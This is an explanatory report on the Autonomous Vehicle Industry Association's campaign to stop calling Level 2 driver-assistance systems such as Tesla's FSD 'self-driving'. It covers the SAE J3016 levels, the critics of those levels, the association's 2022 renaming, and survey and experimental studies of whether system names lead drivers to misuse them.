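# The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association's campaign to separate driver assistance from autonomous driving

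## How the SAE levels separate driver assistance from automated driving

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA) is a US trade group for companies that build, run or supply driverless cars and trucks, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Ford and Uber. It began in 2016 as the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets and took its present name in January 2022. In 2021 it started asking companies, journalists and officials to stop calling driver-assistance systems "autonomous" or "self-driving", because these systems only help a human driver, who must watch the road at all times. It was still making this argument in Congress in 2026.

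The distinction predates the campaign and comes from J3016, a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued it in 2014. The version in use is the April 2021 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which SAE wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. AVIA's chief executive, Jeff Farrah, still cited that version to the Senate in February 2026, in *Hit the Road, Mac* (Farrah, 2026).

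### The terms and the levels

The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to events, planning maneuvers, and signaling with lights or horn. It does not include choosing a destination. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a system can handle, such as road types, speeds, weather, time of day or a mapped area. The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or reaches the limit of that domain, and it requires a human or the system to either continue driving or bring the car to a stable stop. An *automated driving system* (ADS), found only at Levels 3, 4 and 5, is hardware and software that can perform the whole dynamic driving task for a sustained period, even if only within a narrow domain.

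The word "sustained" in these definitions excludes features such as automatic emergency braking, which steps in for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. A car with nothing more than that is at Level 0. So is a car with only conventional cruise control, which holds a speed but does not react to the vehicle ahead.

Four questions then fix the level.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who is the fallback? | Where does it work? |
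|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Human and system, one task each | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, after an alert or an obvious failure | Limited conditions |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
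| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled human could drive |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front while the human steers, is Level 1. A system that combines this with sustained steering is Level 2. SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1 and groups Levels 1 and 2 as "driver support", but in everyday use, and in AVIA's, "driver assistance" also covers Level 2. A system that handles freeway traffic jams by itself, but needs a human to take over when it reaches a crash scene, is Level 3. A Level 5 system may still pull over and wait during a white-out snowstorm, since a human driver would have to do the same.

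An SAE level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car. The same car can offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway feature and Level 4 valet parking.

The role of the person in the driver's seat changes most between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 system can recognize and respond to only some of what happens on a road, so the human must constantly handle the rest and be ready to take over with no warning, even with hands off the wheel. In *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (Brooke and Visnic, 2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, said that a person using GM's hands-free Super Cruise is still driving because another car may cut in or something may fall off the truck ahead.

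At Level 3, the human may stop watching and only has to stay receptive to the system's alerts and to obvious failures such as a blown tire. After it issues an alert, the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds. SAE International compares being receptive in this way to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do and act on without listening for it.

Level 4 removes the need for a human to stay available to take over. Wendling gives the example of a breakdown on a bridge with no shoulder. A Level 3 system may be able to pull over by itself on most roads, but it still needs an available human because it can't guarantee a safe stop everywhere it is designed to operate. At Level 4 the human can be asleep. AVIA uses "autonomous vehicle", a term SAE advises against, only for Levels 4 and 5.

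A level records the role that the manufacturer designed for the human, not how well the car drives. According to SAE, no practical set of tests could establish a feature's level conclusively, so the manufacturer assigns it. Neither poor performance nor misuse automatically changes the level. Someone who dozes off in a Level 3 car is still its designated fallback, and a prototype that engineers intend as Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel to catch its mistakes.

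A higher SAE level does not mean more advanced technology. Driverless airport shuttles have run on enclosed courses at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that can handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

### Two Teslas and a Waymo

Tesla has both driver assistance and automated driving products. Lars Moravy (2026), its vice president of vehicle engineering, told the Senate in February 2026 that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the version for car owners, is Level 2. He classified FSD (Unsupervised), the robotaxi software developed from it, as Level 4.

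With FSD (Supervised) engaged, the software steers and controls speed, while the owner watches the road and serves as the fallback. The system has a wide domain, and Moravy claimed it has the broadest exposure to roads, traffic and weather of any driver-assistance system that consumers can buy. But a wide domain does not raise the SAE level as long as a human has to supervise.

In a Tesla robotaxi with nobody supervising, the software steers, controls speed, watches the road and must bring the car to a safe stop when something fails, but it operates only inside the areas where Tesla offers the service. The same is true of a Waymo within its own service areas, which is why both count as Level 4. A privately owned Model Y can look like a robotaxi Model Y and run related software, but it is not at the same level. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...*, treats the step from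 Level 4 to Level 5 as hard.

A bystander cannot tell whether the car or a person handles the fallback. Suppose a driverless car meets a double-parked van and would have to cross a double yellow line to get past. The car is Level 4 if someone in an operations center sends it instructions and it performs the maneuver itself. If that person instead takes over with a video feed and a joystick, Wendling explained, it is Level 3.

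Tesla's driverless service had grown well beyond a pilot by late 2026. On November 2, Fort Worth became the seventh city where it offered rides without a safety monitor on board, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). A month later, Kothari put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, based on a crowd-sourced tracker. Waymo had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August.

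Tesla did not make clear whether its ten million miles include supervised ones. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the company had announced just over one million *unsupervised* miles in early September. Reaching ten million in 90 days would take about 100,000 miles a day, or under 80 per vehicle in a fleet of 1,300. Either growth alone or a looser count could explain the jump.

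Tesla also says that private buyers may receive the Cybercab, its two-door car with no steering wheel or pedals, before the end of the year. Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they will not be able to use it at first. Level 2 software needs a human supervisor who can take over the steering, which is impossible in this car.

### The dispute over the levels

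Critics of J3016 mostly accept that it is coherent but object to its use outside engineering. In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, Philip Koopman (2021), who works on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the levels describe technology from an engineer's point of view, while drivers need to know what their own job is. He offered five modes for public discussion and left the levels to engineers. Nine months later, in *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, Koopman (2022) cut the five modes to four and declined to map them onto the SAE levels, for fear of carrying over the levels' unwanted associations.

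Koopman's first category, *driver assistance*, covers cars in which the driver always does some of the steering, with help from features such as adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. His categories include no counterpart to Level 0, because practically every new car has some active safety feature. He wants drivers to keep steering so that they stay aware of the road.

*Supervised automation* begins when the car takes over sustained steering and the driver finds it harder to stay attentive. Koopman therefore requires effective driver monitoring, which in practice probably means a camera, and restricts the category to following a road. He thinks supervising a car that also turns at intersections is too demanding for an ordinary owner, though he concedes that this limit might be controversial.

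This limit also has the most serious consequences, because FSD (Supervised) does turn at intersections. Tesla's Moravy reported 5.1 million miles per major collision with the system engaged, against a US average of 699,000. But Koopman's test is whether ordinary drivers do at least as well with automated steering as without it, in comparable cars and conditions. A comparison with a national average across all kinds of cars and roads cannot show that.

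*Autonomous operation* deals with responsibility. The vehicle must handle flat tires, battery fires and being hit by someone else, and it must never force a person to take over. These requirements exclude Level 3 as SAE defines it. They also fill what Koopman regards as a gap in the levels, which cover driving but not the other things a driver does for safety, such as making sure children are buckled in.

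The last category, *vehicle testing*, is meant to close what Koopman calls the Level 2 loophole. A company puts an immature driverless system on public roads with a person behind the wheel and calls it Level 2 to avoid rules that begin at Level 3. Koopman raised this problem in January 2022 in objecting to a Pennsylvania bill that covered only Levels 3 to 5, and he cited Tesla's use of untrained owners to test FSD as a current example. Under his scheme, the company running the test is responsible for safety and must use trained drivers. Calling such a system Level 2 misreads J3016, which sets the level by design intent, whether or not a test driver is present. But the manufacturer declares that intent, and SAE concedes that no test can prove the declaration wrong.

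Koopman's account of Level 3 is weaker. He says the J3016 version makes the driver responsible for monitoring the vehicle and requires them to be ready to take over without any notice. Under the 2021 text, the human does not have to supervise at all, and must act without an alert only when a failure is evident. His complaint that companies use "Level 3" to mean different things is still valid.

Michael Brooks (2026), executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, made the loophole argument to a House subcommittee on January 13, 2026. He objected to the draft SELF DRIVE Act, which would make J3016 the federal classification but apply only to Level 3 and above. It would not cover a Level 2 product, however much of the driving that product did. Brooks wanted the bill to include Level 2. He argued that a human must be able to take over within seconds at both Levels 2 and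 3, and that Level 2 vehicles have been involved in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined.

That count is weak evidence of risk per mile, because driver assistance is in tens of millions of American vehicles, by Farrah's estimate, and higher levels are in comparatively few. It does show where the harm has been, which is enough for an argument about what the law should cover. Brooks is less persuasive when he likens the two levels to each other, because asking a person to respond with several seconds' warning is very different from asking them to respond with none. His objection also applies more to the bill's cutoff than to the standard, since Congress could adopt every definition in J3016 and still regulate Level 2.

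Critics also complain that the level numbers mean little to car buyers. *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles*, by Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, calls the definitions vague for end users and proposes plainer ones based on whether drivers must keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Marketers have added to the confusion with the term "Level 2+". The SAE scheme does not allow fractional levels, and Wendling said that Level 2+ does not exist.

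It is less clear whether better words would help. Researchers at MIT's AgeLab compared the J3016 set with one of their own in *Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* and found a mixed benefit. With both sets, consumers were best at distinguishing the extremes. The researchers suggested falling back on two words, "driving" and "riding". This is a problem for J3016, and nearly as much of one for rival lists of four or five categories, including Koopman's.

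J3016's defenders reply that its critics want a technical vocabulary to serve as a warning label. Wendling called it an engineering standard, "not really aimed at the general public", and a convention that could have been different but is at least comprehensive and consistent. She said people could not even have these arguments without it. SAE's tenth-anniversary review, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), credits it with giving the field common terms to learn with. The charge that the levels misrank cars fails because SAE expressly denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 2.

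It works less well as an excuse for public confusion, because SAE's 2021 text lists media and public discourse among the document's intended uses, and settling the scope of laws among its purposes. Wendling expected some icon for the levels to end up on new-car window stickers. SAE has also published a simplified chart for the public. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, it uses two colors to separate features that need human supervision from features that don't. The two colors roughly match AgeLab's "driving" and "riding", except that a person in a Level 3 car is riding only until the alert sounds.

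## What the association asked for and how it distanced itself from Tesla

Google, Ford, Volvo Cars, Uber and Lyft formed the coalition in April 2016 to push for federal action on self-driving cars. Its counsel and spokesman was David Strickland, a former head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, according to Fortune's *These Major Players Are Uniting for Coalition on Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Nash and Holmes wrote in *New coalition clarifies steps to self-driving vehicles* that one of the new group's biggest goals was to clarify the difference between semi-autonomous technology, which helps a driver, and fully autonomous technology, which replaces one.

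### From a fatal crash to Waymo's change of words

That summer Tesla disclosed the first known death in a car using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Griffith (2016), in *Major Self-Driving Car Lobbyist Talks Safety, Risk, and Tesla Autopilot*, asked Strickland whether the industry should move toward full automation in steps, as Tesla was doing, or go straight there. Strickland said that human error plays some part in 94% of crashes, so the safest design is one with "zero expectation that the human has to intervene", because it doesn't rely on drunk or distracted drivers. He acknowledged that this is much harder to engineer. The 94% figure alone doesn't show that such a design is safer, since software also makes mistakes, and Strickland added that developers would need to be 99.9999% sure of their software.

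Strickland told Griffith that the Model S "is not a self-driving car" because Tesla expected the driver to keep watching the road. Griffith's article opens by calling the crash the first known fatality from a self-driving car, a usage the group later asked journalists to drop. Strickland also feared that one company's risk-taking could convince people that self-driving was dangerous. As a remedy, he discussed having manufacturers foresee how people will misuse a product and build in ways to stop them.

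In October 2020, Tesla sent a beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) to a small group of owners. An industry coalition that included Cruise, Ford, Uber and Waymo criticized the release, arguing that the cars were not truly autonomous because they still needed an active driver, according to Nation Thailand's *Tesla is putting 'self-driving' in the hands of drivers* (2020). *Waymo Ditches 'Self-Driving' Term in Apparent Dig at Tesla* (Milot, 2021) identified the group as the Self-Driving Coalition. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), which Axios (2020) described as a coalition of AV companies, nonprofits and academics, also objected, saying that systems that need human oversight "should not be called self-driving".

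Waymo went further in January 2021 and stopped using "self-driving" for its own cars, which it had called "fully self-driving". In *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* (2021), Waymo complained that "some automakers", which it did not name, used "self-driving" inaccurately. This gave people a false impression of driver assistance, which might lead them to take their hands off the wheel and endanger themselves and others.

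Korosec (2021) reported in *Waymo is dropping the term 'self-driving'* that some industry figures worried Waymo was leaving the term to Tesla. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the driverless-truck company Aurora, thought the industry should agree on clear language instead of renaming its technology in response to another company's marketing. Argo AI, Cruise, Motional and Nuro still used "self-driving" on their websites. KVIA noted that no government body had standardized the term, so the industry's practice of using it only for Level 4 and above was an informal convention.

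### Wolf's two claims and the call to "all stakeholders"

In 2021 Senator Dianne Feinstein of California wrote to NHTSA to ask for more oversight of autonomous vehicles. Chamber of Progress, a tech-industry policy group, agreed with her criticism of Tesla's marketing but objected that she had blamed AV technology for collisions between Teslas and emergency vehicles. "Teslas just aren't AVs, period," said its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich. While criticizing how Tesla marketed its cars, Feinstein had mistakenly treated them as autonomous.

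The coalition's general counsel, Ariel Wolf, told TechCrunch that September that his group kept seeing people confuse driver assistance with autonomous driving. He said this conflation "leads people to misuse the ADAS", meaning advanced driver-assistance systems, and that "the public then looks at ADAS failures and targets AVs", according to Venable's *TechCrunch Quotes Ariel Wolf on Conflation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). A month later, he warned on an SAE podcast that misplaced concerns could "drive down deployment", according to Venable's *Tomorrow Today Features Ariel Wolf on Envisioning a Safer Future* (2021).

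Wolf's safety claim and the reputation claim need different evidence, and a reader could accept either one and reject the other. The safety claim is about what drivers do in cars already on sale, while the reputation claim is about what voters, customers and officials think of autonomous vehicles.

Around this time the coalition issued a general appeal. According to its own later summary, it "called on all stakeholders to clearly distinguish between AVs and driver-assist" to raise consumer trust and understanding. The summary mentions the language used by the industry, policymakers, journalists and the public. The group also produced a graphic contrasting driver assistance with vehicle automation, which The Next Web included in *The auto sector thinks Tesla's full of shit with its 'full self-driving'* (2022).

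Together with AVIA's later testimony and a correction request it sent to a news site, the appeal comes down to two working rules:

- Call a Level 2 system "driver assist" or "driver assistance", whatever its brand name, and do not describe it or the car as self-driving or autonomous.
- Call a vehicle "autonomous" only if it is capable of Level 4 or 5, so that it needs no human supervisor or backup driver.

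Under the rules, the hypothetical headline "Self-driving car causes pile-up on bridge" would become "Driver using driver-assist feature causes pile-up on bridge" if the car was a Tesla running FSD (Supervised), and "Autonomous car causes pile-up on bridge" if it was a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. The Tesla version makes clear that a person was responsible for the car, but the reporter has to know that the feature was on, which police often cannot confirm on the day.

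### The definition and the missing Level 3

AVIA's chief executive, Farrah, gave its fullest definition of an autonomous vehicle to a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Roadway Safety Crisis and Highlighting Community Solutions* (2024). He said that an autonomous vehicle can drive by itself, with no "expectation that a human will be supervising the vehicle's actions", and performs all of the driving task on a sustained basis. Driver assistance, he said, is "important and helpful, but it is not autonomous driving". He repeated the passage almost word for word to the full committee in February 2026. Both times he also equated autonomous vehicles with vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5 automation.

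Those two tests cover different cars. Level 3 seems to pass the supervision test, since the human may stop watching the road, but it fails the level test. Farrah acknowledges in a footnote that SAE counts Level 3, along with Levels 4 and 5, as having an automated driving system. Under AVIA's stricter wording from January 2022, an AV had to need no human operator, "not even to serve as a backup driver", which excludes Level 3.

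A Level 3 car therefore has no name in AVIA's scheme. "Driver assistance" is wrong because the system, not the human, is driving, and the scheme doesn't allow "autonomous" for Level 3. In *New AP Stylebook Guidance Clarifies Language We Use About Self-Driving*, Waymo grouped Levels 0 to 3 together and wrote that their drivers must keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, which is false of Level 3 under J3016. A reporter covering a Level 3 crash would do better to use SAE's term, "conditional driving automation", with a brief explanation.

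### The new name and its critics

The coalition announced its new name on January 26, 2022, according to *Autonomous vehicle coalition changes name to avoid confusion* (Williams, 2022). AVIA gave two reasons in the announcement, which Future Transport-News republished as *Leading Trade Association for Autonomous Vehicles Unveils New Brand*. The first was that it had tripled its membership and grown from a narrow coalition into a full trade association. The second was that the name matched its members' "commitment to precision and consistency" in talking about the technology. AVIA did not mention Tesla, which was not among its 15 members.

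Reporters made the connection to Tesla themselves. In a story for The Verge, which Low (2022) reposted as *Thanks To Tesla, Auto Industry Is Abandoning Term 'Self Driving'*, Andrew Hawkins wrote that many observers took the industry's retreat from "self-driving" as an acknowledgment of Tesla's influence. Futurism (2022) called the change a likely response to Tesla's marketing. Carscoops thought the change seemed aimed directly at Tesla because no other major automaker was calling its driver assistance "self-driving".

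These reports are not fully independent, because Futurism and Global Fleet's *Leading trade association drops 'self-driving' monicker in favour of 'Autonomous Vehicle'* (2022) both followed The Verge. The inference is still strong, because the coalition had openly criticized Tesla's beta 15 months earlier and growth in membership is no reason to drop the word "self-driving". But it remains an inference about motive and does not establish that AVIA renamed itself "because of Tesla".

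Jalopnik objected to the new name in *Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association's New Name Distances It From Tesla And Self-Driving*. It argued that "autonomous" implies a machine that makes independent choices, while these cars only follow their programming and go where people send them. It proposed "Automated Vehicle Industry Association", which would have kept the initials.

J3016 supports the complaint. SAE discourages both "self-driving" and "autonomous", the latter partly because it hides whether a vehicle depends on communication with anyone outside it, as a driverless car does when it waits for instructions from an operations center. AVIA relies on J3016 for its categories, yet it replaced "self-driving" with "autonomous".

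But Jalopnik's alternative, "automated vehicle", would suit AVIA's purpose even less, because it would blur the distinction between driver assistance and autonomous driving that the group wanted to sharpen. SAE calls Level 2 "partial driving automation", so a Tesla on FSD (Supervised) is already automated to a degree.

### The Futurism exchange and the problem of product names

After the renaming, AVIA asked the news site Futurism to remove "self-driving" from a headline about a Tesla that had caused a Thanksgiving pile-up on the San Francisco Bay Bridge, and to add "driver-assist". Its representative wrote that the headline "contributes to conflation in terminology". Al-Sibai published the request and refused it in *Industry Group Not Happy That We Referred to Tesla's "Full Self Driving"*. She agreed with AVIA that Tesla's name for the feature was "wildly irresponsible", but she saw no reason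 for journalists to pretend that the name didn't contain the words "self-driving".

Al-Sibai's defense works for the product's name but not for descriptions of the car. She wrote of "a Tesla in self-driving mode", which drops the capitals and the "Full" and so turns a brand name into a claim about what the car can do. AVIA also overreached, since removing "self-driving" altogether would stop readers from learning which product was involved. A headline such as "Tesla using 'Full Self-Driving' driver-assist feature causes pile-up" would meet both concerns, though it is longer.

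Al-Sibai argued more broadly that Tesla should fix the name. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' association, had already addressed naming in its April 2021 principles for Level 2 systems. Under these principles, a system's name should "reasonably reflect the functionality" and "not imply greater capability", and advertising should meet a similar standard. Ruffo (2021), in *AAI Takes Aim At Tesla With Level 2 Driver Monitoring Principles*, read this as describing Autopilot and FSD. Carmakers with nearly 99% of US new-vehicle sales supported the principles, according to Auto Innovators' *Statement on NHTSA's Crash Reporting for Vehicles with Advanced Driver Assist Systems* (2021). Tesla was not a member of the Alliance either.

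In 2020, the Associated Press changed its stylebook to tell journalists to avoid "semi-autonomous", which implies that a car can drive itself, and to write "partially automated" for cars with driver assistance. The AP still allows "self-driving" as a synonym for "autonomous". It applies both words to vehicles that drive unsupervised for "all or part of a trip", which appears to include Level 3, so a reporter can follow the AP's guidance and still contradict AVIA's definition.

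PAVE also kept the term "self-driving" and tried to prevent its misuse. Its director, Andringa (2021), urged journalists and driving instructors to focus on one message, that no car then on sale to the public was "truly autonomous or self-driving". This was easier to remember than a set of levels, but it would be true only until such a car went on sale.

The most detailed of these efforts covers only driver assistance. In July 2022, AAA, Consumer Reports and other groups expanded their shared list of feature names, *Clearing the Confusion* (2022), and a Consumer Reports release of the same name asked carmakers, regulators, safety groups and journalists to adopt it. The list gives a plain name and a one-line description for features as minor as automatic high beams. Buyers could use it to compare two carmakers' versions of the same feature, which they cannot do with AVIA's single term "driver-assist".

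### What the members stood to gain

AVIA's members benefit if the public does not count Tesla's crashes against them, as Wolf openly acknowledged in his claim about reputation. In AVIA's 2026 testimony to Congress, Farrah said Waymo had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 8.04 for human drivers. That comparison can help the industry only if people understand that the Waymo figure does not cover driver assistance.

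A financial interest does not make the distinction false, and SAE drew it before the campaign began. But the interest is a reason to check whether AVIA's rules also hold when the result is bad for a member. In 2018 a test vehicle belonging to Uber, a founding member, struck and killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Applied consistently, the rules make this an AV crash, although AVIA's phrase about backup drivers could be read literally to mean that the vehicle was not an AV. J3016 classifies a system by what its engineers intended it to do, and AVIA itself describes AVs as going through testing "with trained safety drivers" before they run empty.

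Some AVIA members also sell driver assistance, and the rules apply to their products. Ford was a member from the beginning, and by 2026 General Motors, Honda, Rivian and Volkswagen were members too. The Next Web used AVIA's distinction between driver assistance and autonomous driving to criticize a *New York Times* column by Farhad Manjoo, who had driven a Cadillac with GM's Super Cruise and written about "self-driving systems". GM's driverless subsidiary, Cruise, belonged to AVIA at the time.

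Still, the rules would burden Tesla more than GM, because Tesla would need to rename its flagship software while GM can keep the name "Super Cruise". AVIA would presumably answer the charge of favoritism with Wolf's statement that driver assistance and autonomous driving both have benefits but "target different customers". That position is milder than Strickland's in 2016, when he presented full automation as the safer path, and it better suits companies that sell both.

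### AVIA and Tesla before the Senate

Farrah and Tesla's Lars Moravy testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on February 4, 2026. The committee subtitled the hearing "The Future of Self-Driving Cars" four years after the association changed its name.

Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked Moravy, a Tesla executive, whether the company restricted FSD and Autopilot to mapped areas, as Waymo does with its cars. According to Molla's *Tesla falls after senators voice skepticism about FSD and lack of lidar*, Moravy called FSD (Supervised) "our driver's assistance system" and said it was available on all public roads. He contrasted it with "our fully autonomous solution" in Austin, which was confined to a limited area. Hawkins had ended his 2022 story by wondering what would happen if Tesla ever released a product called "Fully Autonomous", but Moravy used the phrase as AVIA would.

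AVIA and Tesla now largely agreed on how to classify the software but differed over what Tesla may call it. Markey said the name was "very misleading" because drivers cannot rely on the system in the way it suggests. He then accused Tesla of ignoring the best practices of "every other AV company", although his complaint was about FSD and Autopilot, which are driver assistance. Feinstein had similarly conflated driver assistance with autonomous driving in 2021. Markey's confusion was more understandable, because Tesla's Austin robotaxis had made it an AV company by AVIA's own definition, though it was still not on AVIA's list of members.

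## Whether names lead drivers to misuse the systems

Markey's complaint and Wolf's first claim, that confusion leads to misuse, both assume that a name changes what drivers do. The evidence for Wolf's first claim is much better than for his second, that driver-assistance crashes hurt the reputation of autonomous vehicles, but it supports a narrower conclusion than AVIA's.

### What people infer from a name

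AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018) found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. AAA, the motoring club federation, polled 1,003 drivers, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*. But a single percentage for a group of names can't show how many people would have expected the same of a system with a plainer name.

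The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, compared names directly in a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers in 2018, reported in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020). Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 names, picked at random: Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and ProPilot Assist (Nissan). They asked which activities would be safe with each system on, without mentioning the carmakers or explaining what the systems did.

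IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four system names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. For every activity, more respondents thought it would be safe with Autopilot than with any other system, and the other four names differed much less from one another.

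Since the names were assigned at random, differences between drivers probably don't explain the gap. But some respondents must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's, so the 48% may partly reflect Tesla's reputation. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that didn't require hands on the wheel, yet fewer people thought hands-off driving was safe with it than with Autopilot.

Teoh measured beliefs, and few of the respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system. None of the five names in the survey contains "self-driving", the term at the center of AVIA's campaign. "Full Self-Driving" suggests more automation than "Autopilot", so it probably misleads at least as many people, but that is an extrapolation. The survey also can't show whether a journalist's description has the same effect as a carmaker's brand name.

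### One car under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. Ninety people drove the same 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise, its badges covered, for about 31 miles on Maryland freeway. Before driving, each person learned about the system from a booklet, a video or a demonstration. One group learned about it as "DriveAssist", from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other learned about it as "AutonoDrive", from material that stressed what it could do. Both versions were accurate and included the same safety information.

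All but two of the 90 participants understood they had to keep paying attention to the road, but the AutonoDrive group overestimated what the system would handle. Before the drive, they were more confident than the DriveAssist group on all eight questions about whether it would avoid a collision without their help. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using it. Even after the drive, only 44% of them knew the system could not respond to cars beside them, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group.

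AutonoDrive drivers also had their hands off the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for DriveAssist drivers, and their feet off the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54%. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so these figures indicate confidence more than misuse.

The study came closest to testing safety when the system handed back control without advance warning near the end of its mapped area. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% of drivers took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6% in the other group. But the study's statistical test, which used a four-second cutoff, found no significant difference (p = 0.22). A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take over, which makes the longer times hard to interpret.

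The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name, because much else differed between the groups. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with hands behind head, and the video's narrator rushed through the limitations in a flat voice. Singer and Jenness say they can't determine how much the name contributed. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the feature sound more capable than it was, but the group still overestimated the feature. People may recognize that a name is inflated and still be influenced by it, or the rest of the material may have caused most of the overestimation.

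Singer and Jenness also describe a German simulator study, by Körber and colleagues, that measured crashes. Drivers who read an introduction designed to build trust looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly to an urgent handoff and were more likely to crash than drivers whose introduction lowered their trust. This is good evidence that what drivers read beforehand can affect safety. But the simulated car was Level 3, which allows drivers to look away, and the study varied a whole introduction instead of a name.

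### What owners do

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports a 2021 IIHS survey, by phone and online, of 604 regular users of three systems. The table lists activities that owners said they do at least sometimes.

| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the system drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
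| Look away for more than a few seconds, system on (off) | 54% (12%) | 44% (19%) | 22% (10%) |
| Text on a phone, system on (off) | 49% (14%) | 44% (18%) | 19% (10%) |
| Have received a reminder to pay attention | 90% | 84% | 62% |

The name does not seem to be the main influence on how relaxed owners are. Super Cruise's name suggests a better cruise control, yet its owners were the most comfortable not watching the road, ahead of Autopilot's. ProPILOT Assist, which also has "pilot" in its name, had by far the fewest owners who were comfortable doing so.

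This doesn't rule out an effect of names, because the three groups differ in many other ways. Super Cruise lets people take their hands off the wheel, and the other two systems do not. Its owners were also older, with 61% aged 55 or over, while a quarter of the Autopilot owners were under 35. Nine in ten Cadillac owners answered by phone and two-thirds of Tesla owners online, and people may admit different things to an interviewer than they would on a web form. Each group had presumably also seen its own brand's advertising. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of the driver from those of the system's design.

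The headline of IIHS's own summary, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), claims somewhat more than the 53% figure supports, since that figure is about comfort. The figures for looking away and texting are better evidence of misuse, but they also depend on what owners were willing to report.

### Overreliance that grows with use

Another explanation is that drivers come to rely too much on a system, whatever its name, because it works well for long stretches. The Cadillac experiment supports this. After about half an hour of mostly uneventful driving, both groups were more confident. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. The two groups differed on all eight collision questions before the drive but on only three afterwards, largely because the DriveAssist group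 had become more confident. The cautious name and training delayed some of the overconfidence but did not prevent it.

Singer and Jenness cite two earlier studies of adaptive cruise control that suggest why. In one, by Beggiato and Krems, people who had read false descriptions of the system came to understand it more accurately after using it in a simulator. In the other, 15 people drove a real car ten times and tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered. Experience seems to correct drivers' mistaken beliefs only when it includes failures, so people who use a system that rarely fails may understand its limits less well.

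Later work by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) complicates this, because it found that drivers became more willing to stop monitoring the system closely as they gained experience with it. They also did more secondary tasks over time, but they did so with or without automation, so they may simply have grown used to the research cars.

The other part of the rival explanation is that weak driver monitoring lets drivers misuse the systems. IIHS followed drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month and found that they were much more likely to multitask with it on, and that some learned to do so while satisfying its attention checks (*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024). Some owners in Mueller's survey admitted to tricks such as strapping a water bottle to the wheel to fool its sensor.

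Better sensors may not be enough to keep drivers attentive. Super Cruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, yet its owners were the most comfortable with not watching the road. Among owners who had received a reminder while doing something other than driving, about a third of Autopilot and ProPILOT users said they did such activities less often as a result, compared with 7% of Super Cruise users. Nineteen percent of the Autopilot users said they did them more often.

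How the car shares steering with the driver may also matter. When the driver steers within the lane, ProPILOT keeps helping, which encourages the driver to stay involved, whereas Autopilot's lane centering switches off. According to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, IIHS found that such differences affected how owners said they would behave in particular situations.

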